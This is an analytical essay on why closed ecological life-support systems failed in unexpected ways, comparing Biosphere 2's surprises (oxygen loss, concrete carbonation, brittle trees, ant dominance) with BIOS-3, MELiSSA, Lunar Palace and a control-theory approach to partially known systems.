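Lack of oxygen was the most dangerous surprise in Biosphere 2, but there were many others. Trees grew tall and weak, the pollinating insects died, one species of ant took over, and the desert turned into scrub. All of these were failures of the designers' world model, but they have little else in common, and a precaution against one would often have done nothing to prevent another.

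A model can be incomplete in four ways, and a single event can involve more than one of them. A misjudged quantity is a wrong number for a process the model includes, like a wrong coefficient in an equation. A professional gap is a process missing from the model that specialists in another field routinely calculate, like a missing term. An unnoticed subsidy is a condition the outside world supplies so steadily that nobody considers what depends on it until the enclosure cuts it off, like a variable treated as a constant. An unmodelled interaction is an effect of one part of the system on another that the model omits, even if it describes each part well, like a missing product of two variables.

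### What people expected

Donella Meadows (1990), an environmental scientist, toured the building a year before the doors closed and wrote a column about it. The ecologists she met worried that the glass would filter out the ultraviolet light that keeps bacteria and fungi in check. They imagined skin diseases among the turtles, outbreaks of mould and, at worst, a building full of green slime. They expected many extinctions because they were mixing plants and insects from three continents. The ocean was already so cloudy that she could see only a few feet into it. Her fellow visitors, strategic planners from large companies, bet on how much time the crew would spend repairing machinery and doubted that the building would stay sealed for two years.

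*Biospherics and Biosphere 2, mission one (1991–1993)* (Allen and Nelson, 1999) gives a longer list of dangers that the managers had decided to watch. It appeared six years after the first crew came out, so hindsight may have shaped the list, whereas Meadows could not have known the outcome. The table compares some fears from both lists with results reported in Allen and Nelson, Nelson and colleagues, Macmillan's *A desert experiment gone awry* and the journalist Kevin Kelly's book *Out of Control*.

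| Fear | Outcome in the first mission |
|---|---|
| Mould and slime for lack of ultraviolet light | Diseases damaged crops, but plant biomass grew by about half |
| Many extinctions | More than a third of the species died out |
| Weeds merge the biomes into one | The biomes stayed distinct, with several hours of weeding a day |
| A choked ocean | The reef had lost one known coral species by early 1993; the crew had to control nutrients and acidity |
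| Endless mechanical repairs | Maintenance took less than one person's working week, from a crew of eight |
| Nitrous oxide builds up | It rose throughout |
| Oxygen goes too high or too low | It fell to about 14 per cent |

This was a good list of things to watch but much weaker as prediction, because most of the entries gave no cause or rate and some gave no direction. A warning that oxygen might go too high or too low fits any result except a steady level, and nobody could use it to choose a soil or size a buffer. Mills (2025), in *What manmade biospheres can tell us about climate change*, writes that the team anticipated the fall in oxygen and was surprised only by its speed and severity. But Nelson and colleagues, who were running the project at the time, called the decline itself unanticipated.

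The designers of Biosphere 2 took their numbers partly from smaller systems. Allen and Nelson list the Test Module, BIOS-3, Shepelev's work in Moscow and Folsome's one-litre flasks, along with experts' estimates for natural ecosystems. Biosphere 2 had about 375 times the volume of the Test Module, 570 times that of BIOS-3 and 180 million times that of a one-litre flask.

The Test Module was a good guide to fast processes but a poor guide to slow ones. Experiments in it revealed the daily and seasonal swings in carbon dioxide and proved that a small constructed marsh could treat a crew's waste. But people stayed inside for 21 days at most, and at Biosphere 2's average rate of loss, oxygen would have fallen by only 0.3 percentage points in that time. Trials without people could run longer, but the carbon dioxide record that Nelson and colleagues published from one of them covers late June to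 early October 1987, when sunlight was plentiful. The plants sometimes drew the gas down to between 200 and 300 ppm, low enough to slow their growth. Anyone extrapolating from that summer would have worried about too little carbon dioxide rather than too much respiration.

The other precedents were also incomplete. BIOS-3 grew its crops in nutrient solution, so it had no deep soil, and Folsome's flasks had no crew.

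### Sunlight: a misjudged quantity

The designers knew that plants need light and that glass and steel would block some of it. According to Macmillan, the 40 to 50 per cent that got through was less than they had anticipated, and the shortfall reduced the harvest.

Allen and Nelson write instead that the designers knew the frame would block more than half of the light, leaving the plants with about as much as they would get at 50 degrees north, and exposed tropical species to this light to test whether the ecosystems could adapt. They attribute the unexpected shortage to two unusually cloudy years, possibly connected with El Niño. The Test Module gives some support to the claim that the designers knew about the light loss, because it had the same kind of laminated glass and steel frame and the team could have measured the loss there years earlier. However, shading also depends on the size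 and shape of a building.

Whichever number was wrong, its effect is fairly easy to work out. Allen and Nelson report that Biosphere 2 took up at least as much carbon dioxide as it released when the light outside reached 25 moles of photons per square metre per day. In December 1991, the darkest month of the first year, the average was 16.8. For uptake to match release that month, the glass and frame would have had to let through about 60 to 75 per cent of the light, assuming that nothing else changed. So overestimating the light by half was enough to turn the building from a sink for carbon dioxide into a source.

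The effect on food is harder to isolate because pests and diseases also kept the farm from supplying the whole diet. *Out of Control* reports that the crew lost five staple crops and at one point tried to drive mites off the potato plants with hair dryers. The second crew grew all its own food after improvements to the farm, but it was inside only from March to September and never had to farm through a winter.

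Better measurement could have caught this kind of fault, and it would have been inexpensive. A few light sensors under a full-sized section of the frame would have shown how much light it let through, and local weather records would have shown how much cloudiness varied. The designers could not have predicted two cloudy years in a row from those records, but they could have sized the farm for such years instead of average ones.

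### Concrete: a professional gap

Carbonation is the defining example of a professional gap. Civil engineers deal with it routinely, yet 25 years later Nelson still describes the suggestion to examine the concrete as "out-of-the-box", which it was for an ecologist.

The project had already consulted a wide range of experts. Nelson and colleagues name botanists from Kew and New York, marine ecologists from the Smithsonian Institution, entomologists, agricultural researchers and architects, and Allen and Nelson also thank a materials scientist. Including the right specialist was not enough, because nobody was responsible for asking how much carbon dioxide the concrete walls would absorb compared with the amount in the air. An engineer asked to approve a concrete wall would normally check that it could carry its load and that the steel inside would not rust.

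A mass balance would have narrowed the search. The designers could have listed, for each important gas, every material in the building that reacts with it. Concrete would have appeared under carbon dioxide, and one engineer could have estimated the uptake in an afternoon. Asking every specialist to talk to every other is impractical, since twenty fields make 190 pairs. A small trial would have worked only if it had contained bare concrete in a realistic proportion to the air, so the team would have needed either to suspect the concrete already or to copy every material in the building by default.

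### Wind: an unnoticed subsidy

Outdoors, trees grow stress wood in response to bending in the wind. This wood strengthens them and helps their trunks and branches shift into a better position. According to Macmillan, the trees in Biosphere 2 had too little wind to form stress wood, and became brittle and prone to collapse.

The designers had thought about wind but missed that it serves more than one function. Meadows saw blowers meant to pollinate the grasses and grains, though *Out of Control* reports that they hardly moved pollen. Meadows also reports that the budget had ruled out an eight-knot wind over the ocean.

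The fans could circulate 600 cubic metres of air a second, a volume equal to the enclosure's entire atmosphere every five minutes. The rainforest was 44 metres wide and up to 28 metres high, so even if all of that air had passed through it, the average wind speed would have been only about half a metre per second. An eight-knot wind is about eight times as fast and pushes on a tree about seventy times as hard, because the force rises with the square of the speed.

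Weak wind may not be the whole explanation. Nelson and colleagues attributed the leggy growth of mangroves and some other plants, which had long gaps between their leaves, to weak light as well as weak wind. Leigh, Burgess and colleagues (1999), in *Tropical rainforest biome of Biosphere 2*, found that the stems of *Cecropia*, a fast-growing tree, lengthened up to four times as fast as in nature but stayed thinner. A tree growing quickly towards scarce light in air rich in carbon dioxide could become top-heavy even with some wind. It is also unclear how much harm the falling trees did. Nelson and colleagues mention only occasional falls, and compare them with those that open gaps for younger trees in a natural forest.

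The team could have separated the two causes with a small trial, growing two groups of trees under the same dim light, one in still air and one shaken regularly. But nobody runs such a trial without first suspecting that wind affects wood. One way to raise that suspicion is to list everything the planned boundary will block, then ask specialists for every effect each item has. Peter Warshall, who designed the savannah, thought this way. He points out in *Out of Control* that savannahs depend on fire and grazing animals. Fire would have filled the building with smoke, so the crew cut the grass instead.

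### Pollinators, ants, desert and nitrous oxide: unmodelled interactions

The designers worked hard to match species with what they needed. Tony Burgess, one of the ecologists, describes in Macmillan how they had to work out how many flowers a hummingbird visits in a day, when each plant blooms and how much nectar a flower holds, and repeat such calculations about 3,000 times. The hummingbird died despite this work. With 3,000 species there are also about 4.5 million possible pairs, and no team could check more than a tiny fraction of them.

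All of the pollinating insects died out too, and the cause is uncertain. Mills suggests that the glass may have been responsible, because bees use ultraviolet light to find flowers. This is plausible, since Allen and Nelson estimate that the glass blocked more than 99 per cent of ultraviolet light. If so, the help that ultraviolet light gives pollinators was another unnoticed subsidy, and Meadows's ecologists had identified the right variable but the wrong consequence. Another possibility is that the insects starved, since many of the plants needed several years to reach full flower.

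Ants may also have killed the flying insects. *Ecological dominance by Paratrechina longicornis* (Wetterer et al., 1999) compared surveys of the building's invertebrates from 1990 to 1997. The crazy ant, a species that people have spread around the world, was absent from the surveys of 1990 and 1991. By 1993 it was extremely numerous, and in 1996 it made up more than 99.9 per cent of the ants that came to bait. It fed almost entirely on honeydew, the sugary waste of scale insects and mealybugs, and was densest where these insects were. Apart from the ants and the insects that fed them, the only invertebrates still thriving in 1997 were armoured ones, such as millipedes, and tiny ones that lived underground. That pattern suggests heavy predation, but flying insects had already obviously declined by early 1993, about when the ants became so numerous, so the timing does not show which cause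 came first.

The builders had chosen not to keep local organisms out during construction because they thought sterilizing the building and using poisons would be more likely to cause a population explosion than a few stray insects would. An entomologist could have warned them about tramp ants in general, but would have struggled to predict which species would take over or how completely. *Biosphere 2 Reexamined*, based on surveys in 2018, found that the species that did, the crazy ant, was still abundant in every biome examined.

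The desert changed for a different reason. Its designers had aimed for a mixture of open desert and denser coastal scrub, so it started close to the boundary between the two. After closure, shrubs formed dense canopies in places and smothered the succulents, and Nelson compares the result to chaparral. Many accounts blame water that condensed on the cold frame and dripped onto the plants. Nelson and colleagues, writing during the mission, instead linked the change to the crew's irrigation from November 1991 to March 1992. Both sources of water may have contributed. If irrigation mattered most, the managers spread a disturbance from one part of the building to another when they watered the desert to lower carbon dioxide.

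Similarly, according to Macmillan, the crew planted morning glories in every unused space to turn carbon dioxide back into oxygen, and the vines then overran other plants, including crops.

Many tropical grasses use C4 photosynthesis, which concentrates carbon dioxide inside the leaf and helps most in strong light and ordinary air. Biosphere 2 had weak light and plenty of carbon dioxide, so ecologists predicted that the C4 grasses in its savannah would decline. Instead, they spread during the first ten months. Nelson and colleagues do not explain the spread, but several of these grasses grow by runners, and the managers were watering the savannah through the winter. Either advantage could have outweighed a handicap in photosynthesis that researchers had measured separately.

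The rise in nitrous oxide in Biosphere 2 involved both an interaction and a lost subsidy. Allen and Nelson put the increase at about 40 ppm a year, while Allen, Nelson and Alling (2003), in *The Legacy of Biosphere 2 for the Study of Biospherics*, give 34 ppm a month, ten times as much. Outdoor air contains about 0.3 ppm. Both papers attribute the rise to the lack of the ultraviolet light that destroys the gas in Earth's stratosphere. But this cannot explain why the rise was so fast, because nitrous oxide lasts about 120 years in Earth's atmosphere. Even with that ultraviolet light, less than 2 per cent of the gas would have been removed in two years.

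The main cause of the nitrous oxide must have been fertile soil under very little air, and Macmillan blames an excess of soil microbes. The gas lasts 120 years in the atmosphere, which implies that Earth's sources add about 0.0025 ppm a year. Biosphere 2 had a thousandth as much air per square metre of soil, so soil of average activity would have added about 2.5 ppm a year. A rise of 40 ppm in a year would require about sixteen times the average release, which is believable for warm, wet, heavily manured ground. A rise of 34 ppm a month would require more than 160 times the average, so the lower figure is probably right. Even the lower figure was enough to worry doctors, and Macmillan quotes an interim report that the gas could reduce the synthesis of vitamin B12 far enough to damage the brain. Allen and Nelson listed nitrous oxide among their fears, but the builders did not include it in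 the nine trace gases they chose to monitor continuously.

Only the full experiment could have revealed most of these interactions, but the builders could have run it in stages. Warshall would have preferred to seal the building for a year with only microbes and other single-celled life, then add everything else and compare. During that first year, before anyone lived inside, oxygen would have fallen, nitrous oxide would have risen, and much of the expected carbon dioxide would have been missing. The delay would have been expensive, and the trial would not have revealed the problems with the ants, the pollinators or the desert.

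### Species-packing

The designers knew they could not predict which species would survive, so they put in more than they thought the building could support. They called this species-packing. The aim, according to Nelson, was to have several species for each important role, so that if one died out, another could take over. They also planted most habitats with fairly equal numbers of each species and let competition determine which would dominate.

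The rainforest has the best record. Leigh and colleagues report that it started with 282 plant species and had 172 (61 per cent) two years later, and that its diversity resembled that of rainforests on islands. If the designers had planted only 172 species and the same share had survived, about 105 would have been left, so by this estimate packing saved about 67 species. The true number is probably lower, because crowding must have killed some plants that would have lived with more room. The crew also cut back plants that threatened to take over, and Nelson and colleagues believe that diversity would have fallen otherwise.

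For keeping the system running, the number of species matters less than whether every role is still filled. If each species survives with probability p, and n species can fill the same role, the chance that at least one survives is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At the rainforest's survival rate, a role has a 61 per cent chance of staying filled if one species can fill it, 94 per cent if three can and 99 per cent if five can. The animals did much worse. *Half-Earth Socialism* reports that 19 of 25 vertebrate species were lost, and at that rate a role with three candidate species would have only a 56 per cent chance of staying filled.

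The formula also assumes that each species lives or dies independently of the others. That may have been roughly true for many plants, since one might fail for lack of light and its neighbour from a disease. But the pollinators died from something that affected many species at once, whether it was a lack of ultraviolet light, hunger or ants. Adding more species with the same weakness would have done little to keep the flowers pollinated.

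## Fewer species and tighter control: BIOS-3, MELiSSA and Lunar Palace

The designers of BIOS-3, MELiSSA and Lunar Palace grew a few well-studied organisms in separate compartments, the opposite of species-packing, and used machines and human labour to keep the compartments in balance. *Theoretical and experimental decisions in the creation of an artificial ecosystem* argues that the random mechanisms that stabilize natural ecosystems cannot work in small ones, so people have to control the conditions directly. Ellery (2021), in *Supplementing Closed Ecological Life Support Systems with In-Situ Resources on the Moon*, draws the same conclusion from the small buffers in these systems.

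All three of these simpler projects met processes that their designers had not planned for, so the thousands of species in Biosphere 2 may not have been the main source of its trouble. The two that housed crews, BIOS-3 and Lunar Palace, did avoid a runaway loss of oxygen, but BIOS-3 owed some of its stability to flows that crossed its walls.

### BIOS-3: design and closure

BIOS-3 is an underground box of welded stainless steel, 14 metres long, 9 metres wide and 2.5 metres high. It has four equal compartments, which the operators could seal off or connect in any combination. The crew lived in one, and the others held crops or, in the early years, tanks of *Chlorella*. The crops grew in nutrient solution under xenon lamps about half as bright as full sunlight. The lamps stayed on day and night, so carbon dioxide had no daily cycle like the one in Biosphere 2. Each plant room held crops of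 three to seven different ages, which kept oxygen output steady.

BIOS-3's designers did not rely on a large volume of air to buffer changes in carbon dioxide. *Review of carbon dioxide removal and recycling in space* (O'Sullivan, Kohl and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person exhales about 1 kilogram of carbon dioxide a day. Without photosynthesis, three people would have raised the carbon dioxide concentration in BIOS-3 by about half a percentage point a day. Biosphere 2 had more than 200 times as much air per person.

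Salisbury and colleagues count three full-scale runs with people inside:

| Run | Crew | Length | Main features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 1972–73 | Two men and one woman | Six months | Crops alone supplied the oxygen for two months, then crops and algae together |
| Winter 1976–77 | Three men, one of whom left early | Four months | Test of how much food the system could supply |
| November 1983 to April 1984 | Two men | Five months | Crops in all three plant rooms; urine returned to the wheat |

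The crews stayed healthy. Gitelson and Lisovsky (2008), in *Creation of Closed Ecological Life Support Systems*, report that doctors followed them for 10 to 15 years and found no illness they could reliably link to the experiments.

BIOS-3 regenerated all of its air and water, but how much of its food it regenerated is less clear. Gitelson and Lisovsky put it at 93 per cent, while Gitelzon, Degermendzhi and Tikhomirov, in *Closed Life Support Systems*, say only "more than 50 percent" (Gitelson and Gitelzon are the same person). The balance sheet in Salisbury and colleagues implies 77 per cent by dry weight, since each person needed 924 grams of food a day and received 208 from outside. The figures may refer to different runs, or some may count only the plant part of the diet. In the first two months of the first run, the crops supplied only about a fifth of the crew's calories.

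The same balance sheet shows how much a closure figure depends on what it includes. Recycling cut the supplies each person needed from 13.1 kilograms a day to 0.6, a saving of more than 95 per cent. But 10.8 of the 13.1 kilograms were water, which is fairly easy to recycle. More than half of the remaining 0.6 kilograms, 350 grams, was chemicals for the plants' nutrient solution. By the end of the third run, BIOS-3 had retained only about 20 per cent of its minerals on average and 40 per cent of its nitrogen.

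The steel box also leaked very little. Salisbury and colleagues estimate an average of 60 to 80 litres a day, or 7 to 9 per cent of the volume a year. This is about as good as Biosphere 2, although the estimate includes only the air that the operators had to pump in to keep the pressure up, not the exchange in both directions.

### What built up in BIOS-3

Several species of algae and cyanobacteria (bacteria that photosynthesize) release gases that are toxic to plants. Wheeler (2017), in *Agriculture for Space*, reports that these gases compromised some of the early BIOS studies. The algae and plants each did well alone, but their interaction had not been modelled. Removing the algae solved the problem, and after the early years the operators used the algal room to grow crops.

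Because BIOS-3 had no soil to remove harmful gases from people and machines, it used a catalytic converter that heated the air to 600–650 °C and oxidized organic gases to carbon dioxide and water. Over the six-month run, levels of the potentially toxic gases that the team measured varied around steady averages. A later experiment, on the space station Mir in 1996, suggests what can happen when air is not cleaned enough. The wheat grew vigorously, but every head was sterile, apparently because the cabin air contained 1.2 ppm of ethylene, a gas that acts as a plant hormone.

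The converter also contributed to metal contamination. During the second run, concentrations of nickel, aluminium, chromium and lead in the plants and nutrient solutions rose to 10 to 20 times their starting levels, and those of tin, titanium and zinc to two to four times. The team traced the metals to the building and its equipment. Lead and tin came from solder on a net that collected waste water, nickel and chromium from new steel, and several others from a porous filter and the converter's catalysts.

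As with the concrete in Biosphere 2, the designers had chosen these materials for their mechanical or chemical function and had not treated them as part of the ecosystem. The consequences were milder here, as none of the metals reached a harmful level and plant growth did not seem to suffer. Before the third run, the team modified the converter, used different nets and solders, and brought in no new steel. By the end of that run, no metals had accumulated in the plants.

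In the third run, the crew added their urine to the nutrient solution for wheat but not to that for root crops, because the edible part of wheat never touches the solution. The urine brought in sodium, which built up in the solution and the plants, though not to harmful levels. The allowance of common salt was 28 grams per person per day, so two people would have used more than 8 kilograms over the five months. *Development of Nitrogen Recycling Strategies for Bioregenerative Life Support Systems in Space* (Verbeelen, Leys and colleagues, 2021) reports that the salt accumulated in the inedible parts of the plants and that urine alone did not supply enough nitrogen for the wheat.

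The crew dried and stored their faeces, recovering only the water. They burned most of the straw and other inedible plant matter, and did not return the ash to the crops. Salisbury and colleagues use "deadlock substances" for materials that leave circulation like this and cannot easily return. The imported dried meat made up about a quarter of the crew's food by weight.

The microbes in BIOS-3 were never stable. Sick plants carried 10 to 30 times as many as healthy ones, and some species that live on dead matter increased more than a thousandfold. The team thought such outbreaks could have stopped the system. Before the second run, they treated the plant rooms with ultraviolet light. During the run, the crew wore masks near the plants and used stored clean linen instead of doing laundry. These measures made the microbial communities somewhat steadier. The designers had chosen about a dozen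 crops, but the ecosystem was still complex because they could not choose every microbe that lived on the plants or the crew.

### Why the carbon dioxide stayed steady

Carbon dioxide in BIOS-3 ranged from about 0.5 per cent to a little over 2 per cent, above the limit of 0.4 per cent that NASA has set since 2022 for the average over an hour.

The sharpest changes came when the crew burned plant waste. Gitelson and Lisovsky's table of average yields implies about 760 grams of dry inedible matter a day. Burning one day's worth would have raised carbon dioxide in the air by about 0.2 percentage points, and burning ten days' worth at once by about 2 points. Each rise in carbon dioxide came with a matching fall in oxygen. Unlike in Biosphere 2, people decided when dead plant matter turned into carbon dioxide, and the steel walls did not absorb the gas.

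Between these episodes the carbon dioxide concentration held fairly steady, for reasons that are still uncertain. Saltykov, Barkhatov and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling of Gas Exchange in the BIOS‑3 Closed Ecosystem*, point out that photosynthesis in wheat and vegetables stops speeding up at about 0.15 per cent carbon dioxide. The living quarters were at 1 to 2 per cent, so the plants could not have stabilized the concentration by growing faster whenever it rose.

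Saltykov and colleagues consider two explanations. The air may have mixed poorly, so the plant rooms had much less carbon dioxide than the living quarters. The plants could then have responded to a rise, and the concentration in the living quarters would have settled where the gas flowed out as fast as the crew exhaled it. Alternatively, the crew's bodies may have provided the feedback, because some research suggests that concentrations near 1.5 per cent inhibit human respiration.

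Their computer model, which takes its equations and coefficients from BIOS-3 data, can reproduce the steady concentration with either mechanism, so a good fit does not show which one operated. A rough calculation suggests that, for three people to maintain a difference of 1.5 percentage points between the rooms, the rooms could have exchanged only about 110 cubic metres of air a day, less than one and a half times the volume of the crew's compartment. That is slow for a facility that deliberately circulated its air, which makes poor mixing somewhat less plausible, though not impossible.

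In the small model in *Synthetic Ecosystems*, the balance of BIOS-3 is unstable. If either of the disputed mechanisms was at work, the real facility had a stabilizing feedback that the model lacks. Although BIOS-3 had few species, no soil and detailed records, more than forty years after the first run researchers were still working out what had kept its air in balance.

### MELiSSA: a loop of separate reactors

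MELiSSA's designers divided the work of a lake ecosystem among five compartments so that engineers could study and control each one separately.

- **Compartment I** receives faeces, urine and plant waste. A mixed community of heat-loving bacteria digests them without oxygen into carbon dioxide, fatty acids, ammonium and other minerals. The heat suppresses pathogens, and the designers set the conditions to prevent methane, which is flammable and would take carbon out of the loop.
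- **Compartment II** contains *Rhodospirillum rubrum*, a bacterium that uses light and consumes the fatty acids. If these went further round the loop, they would interfere with the next step.
- **Compartment III** contains two bacteria that turn ammonium into nitrate, which is a better fertilizer. Nitrate also avoids a hazard, since ammonium easily turns into ammonia, a toxic gas.
- **Compartment IV** produces food and oxygen. One part grows the cyanobacterium *Limnospira indica* and the other grows crops.
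- **Compartment V** is the crew, who eat the food, breathe the oxygen and return their waste to the first compartment.

The third compartment shows most clearly why the designers wanted so few organisms. *Nitrosomonas europaea* carries out the first of these reactions, and *Nitrobacter winogradskyi* the second:

NH4⁺ + 1.5 O2 → NO2⁻ + 2 H⁺ + H2O

NO2⁻ + 0.5 O2 → NO3⁻

Two known species are easier to study and describe in equations than a mixed community from a sewage works, which could do the same job about as well. Engineers can then use the equations to control the reactor. Control has three levels. Sensors and regulators hold conditions such as acidity, temperature and dissolved oxygen at set values, each reactor has its own control law, and a further system coordinates the reactors. Each reactor needs its own model because its organisms respond to different things. The model for this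 reactor predicts how ammonium, nitrite and nitrate respond to a change in load, so that the operator can minimize nitrite, which is toxic to plants and people.

The reactor holds 8.1 litres, and its bacteria grow as a film on small plastic beads. Over 4.8 years of continuous operation, it converted 95 to 100 per cent of the nitrogen, at loads of up to 1.35 kilograms per cubic metre per day. At that load, the reactor can process about 11 grams of nitrogen a day, which is within the range of 7 to 16 grams that one person excretes.

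Even two species can interact in ways that studying each alone would not show. When researchers lowered the dissolved oxygen from 80 per cent to 40 per cent, *Nitrosomonas* could no longer convert all the ammonium, while *Nitrobacter* still converted all the nitrite it received. When they lowered it again to 20 per cent, *Nitrosomonas* recovered after adapting and took most of the oxygen, and nitrite began to build up. Someone who had seen only the first result would have expected ammonium to build up instead.

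The two bacteria cannot break down urea, the main nitrogen compound in urine, so researchers have tried adding other species. In one study, a community with three added species converted about 94 per cent of the ammonium when the urine was diluted to 5 per cent, but only 35 per cent when it was diluted to 10 per cent. In another study, two of the candidate species stopped the conversion altogether. Letting the urea through to the next compartment would be a poor alternative, because high concentrations damage the photosynthetic machinery of *Arthrospira*, a cyanobacterium that people also grow for food, according to Keller, Goli and colleagues (2023) in *Cyanobacteria and Algal-Based Biological Life Support System (BLSS)*.

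MELiSSA's pilot plant has operated since 2009. Engineers designed it to supply all the oxygen and 20 to 40 per cent of the food that one person needs. They have run its reactors separately and in connected groups, with laboratory rats in place of a crew. In 2023, De Micco and colleagues wrote that the next logical step was to integrate all the compartments on the ground. Engineers have shown that they can run a very simple biological reactor for years, but the plant has never operated as a habitat, so they don't yet know how its complete loop would behave with people in it.

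### Lunar Palace: a small crew as a source of error

Lunar Palace 1 has housed people for longer than any comparable facility. In its first long run in 2014, three people lived inside for 105 days (Verbeelen and colleagues give 106 days and a crew of four). Carbon dioxide ranged from 500 to 5,000 ppm. The 69 square metres of plants could balance the gas exchange of one man and two women, but not of three men.

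The difference is plausible because men are larger on average and exhale more carbon dioxide. If each woman exhaled a fifth less than each man, replacing two of the three men with women would have reduced the crew's output by about 13 per cent, or 0.4 kilograms a day. A surplus of that size in 500 cubic metres of air, the facility's later volume, would raise carbon dioxide by about 440 ppm a day, taking it from the bottom of the observed range to the top in ten days.

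This kind of misjudgement rarely arises in a large population, where differences between individuals average out. Anyone who sized the farm using the same figure for each crew member could have been wrong by more than the system could absorb. But the operators knew which process was responsible and could correct it directly by changing the crew or the area of plants.

The next long run, Lunar Palace 365, lasted 370 days, from May 2017 to May 2018. The facility had two plant rooms, a living area, and places for treating waste and raising insects (Yang, Fu and Liu, 2022, *Microbiomes of air dust collected during the ground-based closed bioregenerative life support*). One crew of four stayed for 60 days, a second crew replaced them for 200 days, and the first crew returned for the last 110. Hao, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Positive mood-related gut microbiota in a long-term closed environment*,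 call it the longest and most closed run of its kind and report that the crews remained physically and mentally healthy.

Both crews consisted of two men and two women, so exchanging them probably disturbed the gas balance less than changing the ratio of men to women would have. Yang and colleagues found different communities of airborne bacteria under the two crews, and traced most of the bacteria to people and plants. They found no difference in what the bacteria could do or in their resistance to antibiotics. All the samples from the first crew came from March to May and all those from the second from October to December, so some of the difference in communities could reflect the season or the age of the system.

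Lunar Palace also recycled less than its record might suggest. Verbeelen and colleagues report that the first long run recovered 20.5 per cent of the nitrogen in urine, because the designers focused on removing pollutants and lost nitrogen when they distilled the urine. The team has since tested a pair of bioreactors as a replacement, and in preliminary trials one removed 80 to 99 per cent of the ammonium.

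### Controlling a reaction without knowing its rate

Control theory offers a way to control a system when part of its model is unknown, whereas the case for simple systems assumes that an operator needs a good model. *Global Stabilization of a Class of Partially Known Positive Systems* (Mailleret, Gouzé and Bernard, 2006) gives the example of an anaerobic digester, a tank in which microbes turn the pollutants in waste water into biogas without oxygen.

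Let S be the concentration of pollutant in the tank, S₀ its concentration in the incoming water, and X the concentration of microbes. Water flows through at a rate u, which the operator controls. The microbes grow at a total rate r, and each unit of growth consumes k units of pollutant:

dS/dt = u(S₀ − S) − kr

dX/dt = r − uX

Nobody knows exactly how r depends on S and X. A constant flow can be dangerous because too much pollutant slows the microbes' growth. During a surge of pollutant, water can carry microbes out faster than they multiply. The remaining microbes consume less pollutant, so its concentration rises further, and eventually the tank contains no microbes.

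Mailleret and colleagues avoid this by measuring r, using the flow of biogas, and setting the flow of water in proportion to it: u = γr, where γ is a number that the operator chooses. Substituting this into the equations gives:

dS/dt = r × [γ(S₀ − S) − k]

dX/dt = r × [1 − γX]

The unknown rate now multiplies both equations. As long as it is positive, it affects how fast the tank changes but not its final state. From any starting point where both are present, the microbes settle at X = 1/γ and the pollutant at S = S₀ − k/γ. The controller reduces the flow whenever the microbes slow down, giving them time to recover.

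The method still requires some knowledge of the system's structure. The operator must know that r is positive whenever pollutant and microbes are present, and must be able to measure r continuously. The same rate must drive both equations, in a known and fixed proportion k. The operator must also know how the flow acts on the tank, and γ must be larger than k/S₀, or there would be no balance point with pollutant left for the microbes to eat. The general theorem also requires that, if the unknown rate were constant, the rest of the system would settle at a single point from any start, which is harder to check.

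Errors in the known part move the balance point. If S₀ is 10, k is 10 and γ is 2, the pollutant should settle at 5, but if k is really 12, it will settle at 4. The system is still stable but at the wrong level, so Mailleret and colleagues suggest a slower second controller to correct the bias.

An unmodelled sink can cause a similar error. If something absorbed a quarter of the biogas before it reached the meter, the controller would behave as if γ were 1.5, and the pollutant would settle at about 3.3. The digester would then only treat less water than planned. A hidden sink was more dangerous in Biosphere 2, because a controller that measured only carbon dioxide could have held that gas near its target while oxygen ran down.

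The method has worked on a pilot-scale digester. Such digesters can contain more than 140 interacting species of bacteria, which no model describes in detail, but the controller needed only a single measurable rate that reflected their combined activity. This weakens the argument that a controllable system must have few species. MELiSSA's third compartment offers similar signals. The first of its two reactions releases acid, so the amount of base the regulator adds to keep the acidity constant indicates how fast the reaction is going.

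### Simplicity against redundancy

The clearest benefit of simplicity in these projects was that people could find and correct faults. With fewer materials and no deep soil, the BIOS-3 team had fewer possible sources to check when they traced lead to a particular solder. They replaced that solder before the next run.

The drawback is that each step depends on one organism or one machine. If a loop has four reactors in a row, each with a 95 per cent chance of running through a mission, the chance that all four do so is only 81 per cent. A spare for each would raise it to 99 per cent, provided the spares did not fail for the same reason as the originals.

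Gitelson and Lisovsky think that living components are less fragile than this suggests. The algal reactor contained about 10 trillion cells, and any survivor could in principle regrow the whole culture. In one test, ultraviolet light cut the growth rate by 70 per cent, but the culture recovered within 24 hours. Machines cannot repair themselves, and Gitelson and Lisovsky report that every failure in their years of experiments was technical. This is good evidence against the common assumption that organisms are the weak part. But trillions of nearly identical cells could all die from the same cause, such as a virus, and the BIOS researchers did not study viruses.

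Verbeelen and colleagues accept that MELiSSA's two-species culture is less robust than a more diverse one would be. MELiSSA uses a mixed community for raw waste, and Lunar Palace let bacteria from its own air and waste water colonize its reactor, which may help the community adapt. A reasonable compromise is therefore to keep the connections between compartments few and measurable, but allow many species inside a compartment as long as their combined effect is measured.

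The International Space Station is simpler still. Its air and water systems are entirely physical and chemical, and cargo ships bring all the food. Unmodelled processes have still caused problems. Astronauts' urine contains extra calcium, which reacted with the sulphuric acid in the urine processor and formed a solid that clogged the pipes. The operators had to reduce water recovery from 85 to 75 per cent until they switched to phosphoric acid. O'Sullivan and colleagues report that a reactor for recovering oxygen from carbon dioxide stopped working after its catalyst became contaminated, and the station now vents the carbon dioxide into space.

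Moving a material that is hard to recycle across the system's boundary can be a sensible choice. Salisbury and colleagues estimate that raising closure from 85 to 99 per cent would increase the planted area from 13 to 56 square metres per person, and lighting power by about the same factor. They suggest that resupplying some materials may be cheaper than recycling them. However, this limits what researchers can learn from an experiment, because a material that leaves the system cannot accumulate in it.

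Minerals left BIOS-3 mainly in ash, for example. The ash came from straw that contained much of the salt from the crew's urine, so throwing it away removed salt as well as nutrients. A lunar base would probably have to return the ash to its crops, and the salt would go back with it. Ellery describes a possible remedy that the BIOS-3 crews never had to try, which is to grow edible plants that concentrate salt, such as saltwort or Swiss chard, so that the crew can eat the salt again.

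## Monitoring: what measurements revealed and what they hid

Air leaking into or out of a closed system can hide a fault, much as discarding ash hid a salt problem in BIOS-3. Biosphere 2 leaked so little that its loss of oxygen was easy to detect, but the cause was still unclear. Monitoring involves detecting a problem, finding its cause, and acting before the harm becomes serious. The managers of Biosphere 2 detected the decline within months and acted after about sixteen months, probably before anyone knew the cause.

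### From the first readings to the explanation

| Date | Oxygen | What people knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 September 1991 | 20.9% | The doors closed, with oxygen sensors already running |
| January 1992 | 18% | The decline was on record |
| May 1992 | about 17%, by interpolation | Allen showed Broecker the graph and pointed out that the expected carbon dioxide was missing |
| 8 September 1992 | 16.04% | The team suspected only reactions in the soil, and was studying isotopes |
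| 13 January 1993 | 14.4% | The managers were about to add oxygen |
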